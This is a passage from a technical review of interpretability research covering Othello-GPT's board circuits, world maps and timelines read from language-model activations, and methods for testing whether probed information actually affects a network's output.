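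A narrower experiment tested whether the trees identify what the neurons do. For each playable square, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that would make a move there legal, one on a diagonal and one along a row or column. They took the neurons whose trees matched the first pattern and ablated them in positions where only that pattern made the move legal. As a control, they ablated the same neurons in positions where only the second pattern did. The table shows how often the move's probability fell to a small fraction of its original value, and how far it fell on average.

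| Measure | Squares | Matching pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls below 1% of its original value | All 60 | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| Falls below 1% of its original value | 48 away from the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.76% of cases |
| Falls below 10% of its original value | 48 away from the centre | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% of cases |
| Average fall in probability | All 60 | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |

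The tenfold difference in the second row leaves out 12 squares next to the centre, which Singh and colleagues excluded after seeing that the method worked badly there. With all 60 squares, the difference is about fourfold, and the average fall in probability is less than twice that of the control. The neurons clearly respond to particular lines, but in more than nine cases out of ten, the move kept at least 1% of its original probability without them. Singh and colleagues conclude that they have missed other mechanisms.

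Part of what they miss may pass through the last layer's attention heads. In a separate experiment, the bachelor's thesis removed the direct contributions of the second to seventh layers from the residual stream just before the last MLP, leaving only the first layer's output and the output of the last attention heads. The top prediction was illegal in 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. The last heads still read from the middle layers, and most of the information in those layers could reach the output through the heads. Pattern neurons can raise a move's score directly, but the last heads also use the same information.

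### Correct moves before a complete board

The account so far assumes that the network works out the board and then uses it to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this order. For each position, they found the earliest layer at which the probe read all 64 squares correctly. They then applied the network's output matrix to the residual stream after each layer and found the earliest layer at which the top predictions were exactly the legal moves.

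In the first half of the game, the complete board usually appeared in an earlier layer than the correct moves. From about move 30, the order was sometimes reversed, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

One wrong square in a far corner could make the board seem to be computed late without affecting any move, so Nanda and colleagues relaxed the test. They tried requiring only 90% of the board to be correct, and then only the squares that make each legal move possible. The model still often computed the moves before the board. The probes may miss part of the board, and they become less accurate late in the game, but irrelevant squares probably don't explain the pattern.

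A shortcut based on the empty squares would explain it. Near the end of the game, most empty squares are legal moves, and the network has the list of empty squares after its first attention heads. It might only need to add a few local facts, such as whether a square is on the edge or which discs surround it. The 2024 search for pattern neurons also found neurons that respond mainly to the move number. These would help the network guess, since corners and edges are more often legal late in the game.

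The network still uses its representation of the board, however. When Nanda and colleagues edited this representation after move 30, the predicted moves changed to fit, with an average of 0.11 errors, compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggest that the network has more than one circuit for finding moves, or that simpler circuits in early layers produce a first prediction, which later layers refine using the board. Both could be true. A second copy of the board, at least a linear one, is a less likely explanation. Singh and colleagues erased the probe's directions for each square after the sixth layer and fitted new linear probes, which did no better than chance.

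Training gives some reason to expect the network's representation of the board to be incomplete. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) examines squares that have no effect on which moves are legal next. The error on the next move doesn't directly train the network to represent these squares. Training does so indirectly, because later positions may use the information and the same weights have to work for positions where those squares matter. The network's record of the board is therefore partly a by-product of predicting other moves, and it need not be complete when the network predicts the current one.

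### A bag of heuristics or an algorithm?

The A4 rule, its misfires and the later repairs suggest that the whole network is what researchers call a "bag of heuristics". On this view, Othello-GPT computes the board by combining the outputs of many rules, each tied to a few squares and right most of the time, rather than by using a single procedure to update it. The researchers who proposed this view in 2024 could not rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm, but they thought the bag of heuristics more likely.

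Several observations are consistent with the network using imperfect rules. The probe's reading of a square often changes back and forth between layers before it settles, as it would if the rules were outweighing one another. Despite having 25 million parameters, the network also makes occasional mistakes that no correct Othello program would make. He et al. suggest that some such mistakes occur because attention heads copy outdated colours from earlier moves, and the signals that should cancel them are sometimes too weak.

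The word "heuristics" may mislead, because it implies that the network failed to learn a better method, and there may be none that fits in the network. The network can't replay the game, so it has to work from provisional boards. It also can't easily apply one rule all over the board. A program can loop over the squares, but a transformer has to check every line within the same few layers, and separate neurons for separate lines may take no more capacity than a general rule applied hundreds of times in parallel. A long list of rules can also be an algorithm if a short description generates the whole list, such as "for every square and every direction, check for this pattern".

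The pattern neurons come close to a list derived from the rules of Othello, because they match the actual conditions for a legal move and cover most of the lines on the board. The A4 neuron does not belong on such a list, since it gives the wrong answer whenever B4 or C4 should stay "mine". The case for heuristics is therefore stronger for the step from moves to board than for the step from board to moves. That case still rests on few examples, and the broadest test of flip rules failed.

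The rules may also be less independent than the word "bag" implies. Chawla and colleagues trained networks on two versions of Othello with different rules and found a signal in the middle layers that identifies the game. Editing this signal changed which game's rules the network applied to an opening that was legal in both, while a matched control edit did not. So a single signal can switch many rules together, at least in a network that has to learn two games.

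Some researchers hoped that a smaller network, with less room for special cases, would have to learn something more general. The small networks studied by He and colleagues and by Zhang don't support this so far. Many of their features still concern particular squares, and Zhang's features become harder to describe in deeper layers.

A more decisive test would be to write out all the rules, run them in place of the network, and see whether they produce the same boards and the same mistakes. The replacement experiment by Singh and colleagues is a step toward this, but their trees take the true board as input, so it can support an account of how neurons respond to a known board but not of how the network worked out that board from the moves.

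## What do the maps and timelines found in language models show?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) used linear probes to recover a recognisable map of the world from the activations of ordinary language models. Othello-GPT could learn to compute a board position because it follows from the list of moves by fixed rules, but the latitude of Cairo doesn't follow from the word "Cairo". A language model has to learn it from text about the city, and little of that text mentions latitude.

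### Reading coordinates from names

Their data consisted of six lists. Three contained places (worldwide, in the United States and in New York City) with their coordinates. The others contained historical figures with their year of death, songs, films and books with their release dates, and New York Times headlines with their publication dates. Gurnee and Tegmark ran each name or headline through the Llama-2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and saved the activation at its last token. At each layer, they fitted a linear probe by ridge regression:

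Ŵ = argmin ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖² = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY

Each row of A holds the activation for one name, and the same row of Y holds its latitude and longitude, or its date. The first term pushes the predictions AW towards the true values. The second is a penalty that keeps the weights small, and λ sets its strength. Without it, a probe with 8,192 weights per coordinate could fit accidental patterns in the training names. The columns of Ŵ are the directions for latitude and longitude.

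The usual score for such a probe is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. In the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places worldwide and 0.84 for historical figures, but only 0.36 for New York City, where many entries are obscure schools, bridges and housing projects.

The probes' accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off, and it was higher for larger models. Probes with a hidden layer barely improved on the linear ones. Accuracy was also almost the same whether the prompt asked for a place's coordinates or contained only its name. Gurnee and Tegmark suggest this is because the text after a name could be about anything, so training favours activations that are useful for any question about the place.

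### Could country labels produce the map?

Suppose the activations contain a separate direction for each country, which indicates only whether a place is in that country. A probe could then compute

latitude ≈ 46 × (in France) + 36 × (in Japan) − 34 × (in Argentina) + …

and put every place at the centre of its country. The map would look convincing, but the activations would contain only a list of countries. All the geography would come from the coordinates that the researchers used to fit the probe.

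Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves, and *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) measured how much of the result it could explain. Guessing that each place is at its country's average position gives an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than the probe's 0.91 on the largest Llama-2 model. A score of 0.91 therefore can't show that a model represents anything finer than countries.

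A better test is to fit the probe without any places from one country and then apply it to that country. If the activations held only separate country labels, the probe would have learned nothing about the missing one. Gurnee and Tegmark measured the result by proximity error. For Lyon, this is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to Lyon's true location than Lyon's own predicted position is. Chance is 0.5. They ran similar tests on the other datasets, with these results for the 70-billion-parameter model:

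| Dataset | R² | What they left out | Error with it included | Error with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.911 | A country | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| US places | 0.864 | A state | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| New York City places | 0.359 | A borough | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures | 0.835 | A century | 0.115 | 0.119 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.885 | A decade | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines | 0.746 | A year | 0.182 | 0.200 |

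For world places, the error more than doubled but stayed far below the level expected by chance, which rules out the possibility that the model stores only unrelated country labels. The probe tended to place the country left out of its training data in the right direction relative to the others, but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has its own geometry and that the probe memorises how to convert it into latitude and longitude.

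The test doesn't rule out broader labels. Features for "Spanish-speaking", "tropical" or "in Southeast Asia" would also put a missing country near its neighbours, and Gurnee and Tegmark accept that a hierarchy of such features could explain their results.

The US data show that the map contains more detail than which country a place is in. A probe fitted only to US places reached an R² of 0.86, which country labels can't explain. Leaving out a whole state raised the error only modestly, which suggests that state labels don't fully explain the result either. The evidence doesn't extend to locations within a city, because the error came close to chance when the researchers left out a borough of New York.

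Barenholtz also found that Llama-2-7B's activations contain some information about where places are within their countries. The correlation between predicted and true positions within a country was only 0.35 for latitude and 0.23 for longitude. But the correlations rose to 0.55 and 0.53 when Barenholtz removed everything from the activations that country labels could predict and fitted a new probe to the rest.

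A harder test left a whole continent out of the probes' training data, and every probe then did worse than guessing the average position. The probes had to extrapolate, since without the Americas, for example, hardly any training places lie so far west. A model with one clean axis for latitude and another for longitude would probably have passed this test, so Llama-2-7B's representation of geography is probably messier. Gurnee and Tegmark guess that the model uses a mesh of reference points at several scales and describes each place as a mixture of the nearest ones.

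The timelines look more robust than the maps, because leaving a century out of the probe's training data hardly raised its error, but they are coarse. The historical figures died over a span of nearly 3,000 years, so a probe can score well by getting the century roughly right. Barenholtz found that half of the probe's predictions for Llama-2-7B were off by more than 95 years. Among figures who died in the same century, the correlation between predicted and true dates was 0.12.

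### How text statistics produce a map

Much simpler models also contain rough maps. A static word embedding has no layers. It gives each word a single vector, calculated from the words that tend to appear near it, and that vector is the same in every context. When Barenholtz represented each name by the average of its words' vectors, linear probes reached an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for coordinates and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

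Because this method averages word vectors, it can't distinguish two places with the same name. Barenholtz therefore also tried vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These reached 0.79 for both coordinates, as good as a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. Llama-2-7B was still more precise on the same places, with a median error of 758 km against 2,448 km.

The words with vectors most similar to those of eastern or western places suggest what the probes pick up. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western places to the names of American universities. Each of these words is a weak clue to longitude, and a probe can add up many such clues.

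Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explain mathematically why the clues form a map. Let P_i be the probability of word i in text and P_ij the probability that words i and j appear near each other. Word embeddings depend on how far P_ij exceeds the chance level, P_i × P_j. Karkada and colleagues assume that, for words that share a scale such as time or location, the excess depends only on the distance between them:

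P_ij = P_i × P_j × C(distance between i and j)

For the months of the year, this means that March and May appear together about as much more often than chance as August and October do. If we put these values in a table with a row and a column for each month, every row is the row above it shifted by one place. The main patterns of variation in such a table, its eigenvectors, are always waves. Earlier work had shown that word embeddings learn the strongest eigenvectors of this table, so month m, at the angle θ = 2πm/12, gets the coordinates

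(a₁ cos θ, a₁ sin θ, a₂ cos 2θ, a₂ sin 2θ, …)

The first two put the months on a circle in calendar order. If C falls off exponentially with distance, as it roughly does for months and years, the slower waves have larger amplitudes a, so the circle dominates. Years don't wrap around, but their coordinates are also waves. A linear probe can recover the year by adding up the waves, and each faster wave makes the estimate more precise. Locations work similarly in two dimensions. The shapes Karkada and colleagues calculated for months and years closely match those they found in word embeddings and a large language model.

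Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that named two months and trained word embeddings on the remaining text. The months still formed a circle, because the use of many other words also varies with the time of year, and together these words preserve the order of the months.

Commercial text-embedding models contain the same kind of information. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) subtracted the embeddings of early speeches by US presidents from those of late ones, and used the resulting direction to put other speeches in approximate date order. They did this without training a probe or accessing the models' internal activations.

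If predicting nearby words is enough to create a map, finding a map in a model is poor evidence that the model uses it for geography. A model could still use a map that came from word statistics. Barenholtz compared only what probes can read, so those results aren't evidence either way about whether a model uses its map.

### Neurons that track time and place

Gurnee and Tegmark looked for neurons whose input or output weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. Such a neuron reads or writes roughly what the probe measures. The activation of one of them, neuron 3610 in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B, had a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books.

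To test it, they gave the model prompts that named a famous work and its creator and ended with "was written in 19", so the next token had to supply the decade. They then held the neuron at a series of fixed values. In all their examples, changing this one value could change the decade the model rated most likely. This is evidence that the neuron influences the dates the model predicts. The test doesn't show how the model gets from a title to the neuron's normal value, or how much of the normal answer depends on that value.

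They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, and looked for where in Wikipedia the model's loss on the next token rose most. One space neuron mattered for predictions in sentences such as "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in", where the next word is "Europe". The loss there rose by 1.97, so the probability of "Europe" fell to about a seventh of its former value. The other space neuron mattered mostly for predicting temperatures and climate classification codes, which makes sense because climate varies with latitude.

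The results for the time neurons are harder to interpret. The model lost accuracy on a few dates without neuron 3610, but most of the ten worst cases were titles of songs and albums. Knowing the era might help the model narrow down a title, or the neuron might have several unrelated roles. Gurnee and Tegmark list only the ten worst cases for each neuron, so it is unclear how much any of the four neurons matters overall.

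They call their findings "basic ingredients of a world model". They "conjecture, but do not show" that the model uses these ingredients in a larger model of the world for inference and prediction.

### Editing dates works better than editing places

Other researchers have edited directions instead of single neurons. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, asked Llama-2-13B for the birth year of the philosopher Karl Popper. The model correctly answered 1902. As they pushed the activations further along one of the directions they had found for birth years, the answer moved to 1929, 1957, 1968 and finally 2012. Across 100 people, the rank correlation between the strength of the edit and the stated year was 0.84. For the longitude of places, the corresponding correlation was only 0.55.

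The edits were not very specific. Changing someone's birth year also changed the model's answer about their year of death, with a correlation of 0.68. Some of that is reasonable because human lifespans are limited. But in the smaller Llama-2-7B, edits affected untargeted properties almost as consistently as targeted ones, with average correlations of 0.53 and 0.65 respectively. Heinzerling and Inui suspect that some of these directions represent something like "a larger number" in general. An edit to the population of Zittau, a German town, raised the model's answer from 40,000 to 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth.

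El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, tested a more complex use of dates than stating a year. They asked Llama-3-8B whether one person was born before another, edited the activation at the second person's name, and counted how often the yes-or-no answer changed. Edits along the birth-year and death-year directions changed it much more often than random edits did. Only edits in roughly the first half of the layers had this effect, which suggests that the model extracts the relevant information from the name before the later layers.

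El-Shangiti and colleagues conclude that the model first retrieves the two dates and then compares them. Their results fit this account, but they counted any change of answer as a success, even if the new answer was wrong for the edited date. A stricter test would move a birth year by a known amount and check that the answer changes only when the edit reverses the order of the two births. The researchers also did not identify which components make the comparison.

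The same method produced weak results for latitude. The model correctly answered only 56% of questions about which of two places had the higher latitude, compared with about 50% for guessing, and edits along the latitude direction changed its answers only slightly more often than random edits did. The probe could read latitude from the model easily, with an R² above 0.8, but there was little sign that the model could compare latitudes.

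In *More than Correlation*, Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023) had earlier tried to show that two smaller models use location. In one experiment, they asked the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo which country a city is in. They used a probe's gradients to push the city's activation towards or away from the one that would match its true coordinates. Pushing it away reduced accuracy to almost zero, but pushing it closer raised accuracy by only 0.0018.

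Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already near its limit, so better coordinates couldn't help. But Nanda's worry about gradient edits applies here too. Taking 80 gradient steps away from the right answer may have left the activation too abnormal for the model to answer well, whether or not it uses coordinates. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also objects to the measure. GPT-Neo learned only to predict text, so on this view researchers should compare its answers with what text makes probable, not with the truth.

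A targeted edit is more informative, because it should produce a particular wrong answer. Chen and colleagues gave Tokyo the coordinates of Buenos Aires and passed the result to a classifier they had trained to name a city's country from the last layer. The scores for Argentina and Brazil went up and those for Japan, China and South Korea went down, but the answer did not change. By contrast, edits to Othello-GPT's board changed its predicted moves.

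Country questions are also a poor test of whether a model uses coordinates, since it could answer them from a country label alone. Asking which of two towns in the same country is further north would be better, because the model couldn't answer that from the label.

### Left, above and behind

A model might handle the layout of a scene described in its prompt differently from geography it learned in training. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (Tehenan, Moya and colleagues, 2025) tested a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on sentences such as "The cup is above the table". Linear probes identified the stated relation almost perfectly. After the researchers reduced the activations to a few dimensions, opposite relations pointed in nearly opposite directions, and the sum of "above" and "right" nearly matched the direction for "diagonally above and to the right", with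 a similarity of 0.99. In the full activation space, the similarity was only 0.39, so this geometry describes just a small part of what the activations contain.

They then added the direction for one relation to the activation at the last token of the prompt and asked the model where the object was.

| Relation added | Model named it |
|---|---|
| Above | 100% |
| Below | 100% |
| Left | 100% |
| Right | 79% |
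| In front | 62% |
| Behind | 5% |
| All six | 74.3% |

Tehenan and colleagues conclude that the model uses this spatial representation. But they made the edit just before the model answered and counted it as a success whenever the model named the relation. A direction that only made the word "above" more likely would pass this test without changing the model's layout of the scene. A more convincing test would be to move one object and then ask about its position relative to a third. The edit also failed almost completely for "behind", which is hard to reconcile with a single three-dimensional space, since the direction for "behind" should be roughly the reverse of the one for "in front".

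Harder tasks require a model to combine several relations or follow a series of movements. *From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave such tasks to models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. In English, the best R² was about 0.4 for both the relative positions of objects and the coordinates reached after a series of moves. The information was clearest in the middle layers and faded towards the last ones.

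Interventions showed that some of the spatial information affected the answers. When An and colleagues inserted middle-layer activations for a different position, the answers shifted towards that position, while edits to the last layers had little effect. They describe the information as "weakly integrated" into the final predictions. The fading alone is weak evidence for this, because a model no longer needs the coordinates once it has computed an answer. Better evidence is that the models often answered incorrectly even when a probe could partly read the position. For example, Qwen2.5-7B answered only about half of the English questions on relative position correctly.

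The probes completely failed to read which way a traveller was facing after several turns, and the models answered questions about this at close to chance. But removing the features that An and colleagues had identified as spatial reduced accuracy on this task by 29%. The models may store the direction in a form that a linear probe misses, or those features may do something other than track it.

Behavioural tests show a similar gap between having geographical information and using it. In *Around the World in 24 Hours*, Holtermann, Röttger and Lauscher (2025) gave models the time in one city and asked for the time in another. Llama-3-70B did simple clock arithmetic almost perfectly but got only 56% of these questions right. Stating the time zones in the prompt helped mostly for cities whose time zones the models could already give correctly. Newer models may well do better, but the models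 tested evidently did not reliably combine the facts they had.

### No traced path from a coordinate to an answer

To explain how a model answers "Is Cairo's latitude higher than Jerusalem's?", researchers would have to identify at least the components that retrieve a latitude from each name, the attention heads that bring the two values together, the neurons that compare them, and the route from the comparison to "yes" or "no". Gurnee and Tegmark expect the retrieval to involve the same early and middle MLP layers that retrieve other facts about a name, but they did not test this. None of these studies traces a circuit that uses coordinates or remembered dates to answer a question, and we know of no published study that does, though one may exist.

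In a related case, researchers have traced how Claude uses a representation of line length to decide where to break a line of text. Gurnee and Tegmark mention another case, a circuit that Hanna, Liu and Variengien found in GPT-2, an early language model, for choosing a year later than the one in the prompt. That circuit starts from a year written in digits, so it doesn't have to retrieve a date from someone's name.

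## When does information that can be read from a network affect its output?

A probe could easily read latitudes from Llama-3-8B, but the model did little better than guessing when it had to compare two of them. Researchers studying grammar had found the same gap between what a probe could read and what a model used years before anyone looked for maps in language models. Even earlier, they had worried that the probe might have learned the property itself instead of reading it from the network.

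### How much did the probe learn by itself?

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model from 2018. For comparison, they built a control task by giving each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. ELMo can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

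| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the probe with a hidden layer does nearly as well on meaningless tags, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real task is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised the probe's selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy.

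The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but they were more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that accuracy was higher on the first layer simply because that layer makes it easier to identify the word.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that random tags make an unnatural comparison. "Love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but in the control task it always has the same tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag. Researchers still use control tasks, but some now design them to test for a particular shortcut. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will produce the right answer. States from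 early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. Shuffling the labels among states at the same position tests for this, and all 50 main probes did better on the real labels than on the shuffled labels.

### Removing a property

Even a selective probe doesn't show that the network uses the information the probe reads. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested for use by removing information about grammatical properties from the activations of BERT, an early transformer that predicts missing words, and measuring how well BERT still predicted words.

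They fitted a linear probe for the property and projected the activations so that this probe could no longer read anything from them. Then they fitted a new probe to what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Removing anything from an activation can do damage, so for comparison they also removed the same number of random directions. Before any removal, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

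| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy without the property | Word accuracy without random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (45 types) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
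| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes could read where phrases start and end from BERT's activations, but BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing information about parts of speech harmed its predictions far more than removing random directions did, which is good evidence that BERT uses this information. The evidence for grammatical relations is weaker, because removing them took out 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and removing 738 at random was almost as harmful. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy had essentially no correlation with how much removing a property harmed BERT's predictions.

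Elazar and colleagues removed the information about phrase boundaries just before BERT's output, and they suggest that the network may have used it in earlier layers. The input also contained the words BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid those words, removing information about phrase ends lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.3%. So phrase ends may matter slightly when BERT has to infer a word.

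Some researchers don't think a probe's findings need this kind of test. Hewitt, in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information*, imagines a box that solves hard logic puzzles but writes the solutions in a code of two nonsense words. Anyone who works out the code can then get the solutions with little effort, so the box has done useful work. Similarly, information that doesn't affect a language model's current output may matter after someone adapts the model to another task. This is a good reason to measure what probes can extract, but it doesn't show that a probe's result explains the current output.

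### Three criteria for representation

Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, draws on the philosophy of cognitive science to propose three criteria for when activations represent a property. The activations should carry information about the property, the network should use that information in its task, and it should be possible for the activations to misrepresent it. Harding presents these criteria as building blocks for a theory of representation and doesn't claim they are a complete definition.

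The misrepresentation criterion matters for explaining errors. In Harding's example, BERT has learned to judge whether sentences are grammatical and wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room". A possible explanation is that it treated "waltzes" as a verb, which only makes sense if an activation can represent a noun as a verb.

Harding uses probes to define a test for each of the last two criteria. To test for use, a researcher removes the information that the probe reads and checks whether performance falls. To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activation so that the probe classifies "waltzes" as a noun, and checks whether the network accepts the sentence.

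A network can also make an error when its activations carry the correct information but the output doesn't follow it.

### Right answers on the model's errors

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, gave models prompts that assign "apple" to one key and "banana" to another, with filler text after each, and asked for the first key's value. They studied only the errors where the model answered with a wrong value from the roughly 50 possible ones. With 256 tokens of filler in each gap, a linear probe on the last layer of Qwen2.5-3B recovered the right value on 74% of these errors.

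The chance level of about 2% used for comparison is too low. Each prompt contains only two values, so a decoder that could identify the two words present, but not which key each belonged to, would be right about half the time. A score of 74% is still better than that, but much less striking.

Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, explain why even a perfect probe would leave a gap in the argument. Let Z be the right answer, R the final activation, S the network's scores for the possible answers, and Ẑ the answer with the highest score. The conditional entropy H(Z|R) measures how uncertain Z remains once R is known. The network computes S from R and Ẑ from S, and neither step can add information about Z, so

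H(Z|R) ≤ H(Z|S) ≤ H(Z|Ẑ)

Comparing a probe with the network's answer covers only the two ends of this chain, so information missing from the answer could still be in the scores. In the paper's example, Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1, R equals Z, and the scores are S = (0, Z − 2).

| Right answer | Score for 0 | Score for 1 | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

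The network always answers 0, so it is wrong half the time. A probe on R gives the right answer for all of those errors, but so does a decoder that uses only the scores, because the second score is −1 exactly when the right answer is 1. The three entropies are 0, 0 and 1 bit. No information about the right answer is lost before the final choice, and adding 1.5 to the second score would fix every error.

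Ravulapalli and Chadha tested whether information is lost between the final activation and the output scores in Pythia-1.4B, a model with published checkpoints from throughout its training. Each prompt paired six names with six words and asked for the word paired with one of the names. They fitted one decoder to the final activation and another to the scores, then tested both on prompts with different wording. On 193 errors by the fully trained model, the two decoders had almost the same loss (difference −0.007, 95% interval −0.179 to 0.162).

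The test gave no sign that the activation held more information than the scores. However, the test was weak, because the decoders found the right word on only 14% and 18% of the errors, which is about what picking one of the six words at random would achieve.

They also corrected 174 of 271 errors in the same model by pushing an activation from the model's own answer towards the one a probe had read. A random push of the same size corrected 21. This shows that later layers respond to changes along the probe's direction, but not that they rely on that direction when nobody intervenes.

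### Readable features with little effect

Even when a probe detects a property that affects the output, it can be a poor guide to the features responsible. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B. They showed the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations at layer 20 into 16,384 features, then ranked the features in two ways. The first ranking used |w·d|, the alignment between the probe's weights w and the feature's direction d. The second used how strongly a small change in the feature would alter the difference between the scores for "True" and "False". Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists, although fewer than one would be expected by chance.

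Ablating 16 of the shared features changed 13% of the answers, and ablating 54 changed 27%. Ablating features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the ablations hadn't simply broken it.

The gap was narrower when the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half. Shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and probe-only features changed 8.5%. Part of the difference also comes from the selection method, because the researchers chose the shared features partly for their estimated effect on the output.

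When the researchers chose 16 features by both their activity and their alignment with the probe, ablating them changed 17.6% of the answers, against 6.1% for the 16 best-aligned features. The probe's signal included features that affect the output, but their alignment with the probe's weights was a poor way to find them. In a sample of 800 statements, ablating 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way. This ablation made the model less likely to answer "True" and did not make it more accurate.

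Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, found less evidence that a network uses the information probes can read from it. They studied a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, one more often than the other. By the last step, linear probes were about 90% accurate at reading facts such as whether a Sudoku row breaks the rules or whether a path through a maze connects the start to the goal. But ablating the probes' directions affected performance about as much as ablating random directions.

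The states themselves affect the output. In Sudoku, ablating the entire slower state at every step reduced the accuracy of the filled-in cells by 19.3%, and replacing it with the state from another puzzle shifted the answer towards that puzzle. In mazes, probes could read information about the whole path from both states, but for most of the computation, only swapping the faster state did much damage to the path.

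Rodrigues and Kang conclude that the network spreads its computation across many directions. Ablating the 50 features that a sparse autoencoder ranked highest had no more effect than ablating 50 random ones, which supports this view. But the probe results alone could also mean that the network stores redundant copies of a variable. For this reason, Elazar and colleagues kept fitting new probes until none worked.

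A failed edit is also hard to interpret in *Encoded Early, Used Late*, which studies how a model infers its partner's expertise. The study used Llama-3.3-70B and 28 artificial dialogues about planning research, with participants ranging from a high-school student to a professor. Probes worked best at layer 8, where they identified the partner's level with 79% accuracy, compared with 25% by chance. By layer 40, accuracy had fallen to near chance.

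For the edits, the researchers took pairs of dialogues that differed in one participant's expertise and added the difference between their activations to one of them. They measured the effect as

E = (p_patched − p_target) / (p_source − p_target)

Here p is how confident a probe at the last layer is that the partner has the source dialogue's level of expertise. The target is the edited dialogue, so E = 0 means the edit had no effect and E = 1 means the last layer looks as it would in the source dialogue. E was 0.01 at layer 8 and 0.86 at layer 36.

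This measure depends mainly on a second probe rather than on what the model writes, although the late edits also replaced about a third of the five most likely next tokens. The layers are also hard to compare. After an edit at layer 8, the model still has more than 70 layers in which it can presumably gather information about the original partner from the earlier messages, while an edit at layer 36 leaves fewer. The early edit may therefore have failed because the model has other sources for the same information, even if it does use what is at layer 8.

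### Used in one task but not in another

Whether information affects the output also depends on what the model is asked. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both activate on the word "green" and promote related words. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, suppressing one feature changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

The second feature mainly connects to later features for writing colours as hexadecimal codes. When the model was asked for the hexadecimal value of green, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue. So the model can use the feature, but doesn't need it to answer the question about grass.

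Anthropic then tested whether these connections help to predict which feature will affect an answer. The researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar features and asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group. Only one feature per group changed the answer to a given prompt. They scored its position in the ranking from 0 for first to 1 for last, so random guessing would average 0.5. Claude averaged 0.457 when given only the texts that activate each feature most strongly, 0.381 when also given the downstream connections, and 0.355 when the tokens that each feature promotes were added. The gain from the connections is modest, and the test is very small.

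Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, from July 2026, examines how use depends on the task more broadly. Its method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change to the activation h at one layer would affect the final activations at that position and later ones. It averages this over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

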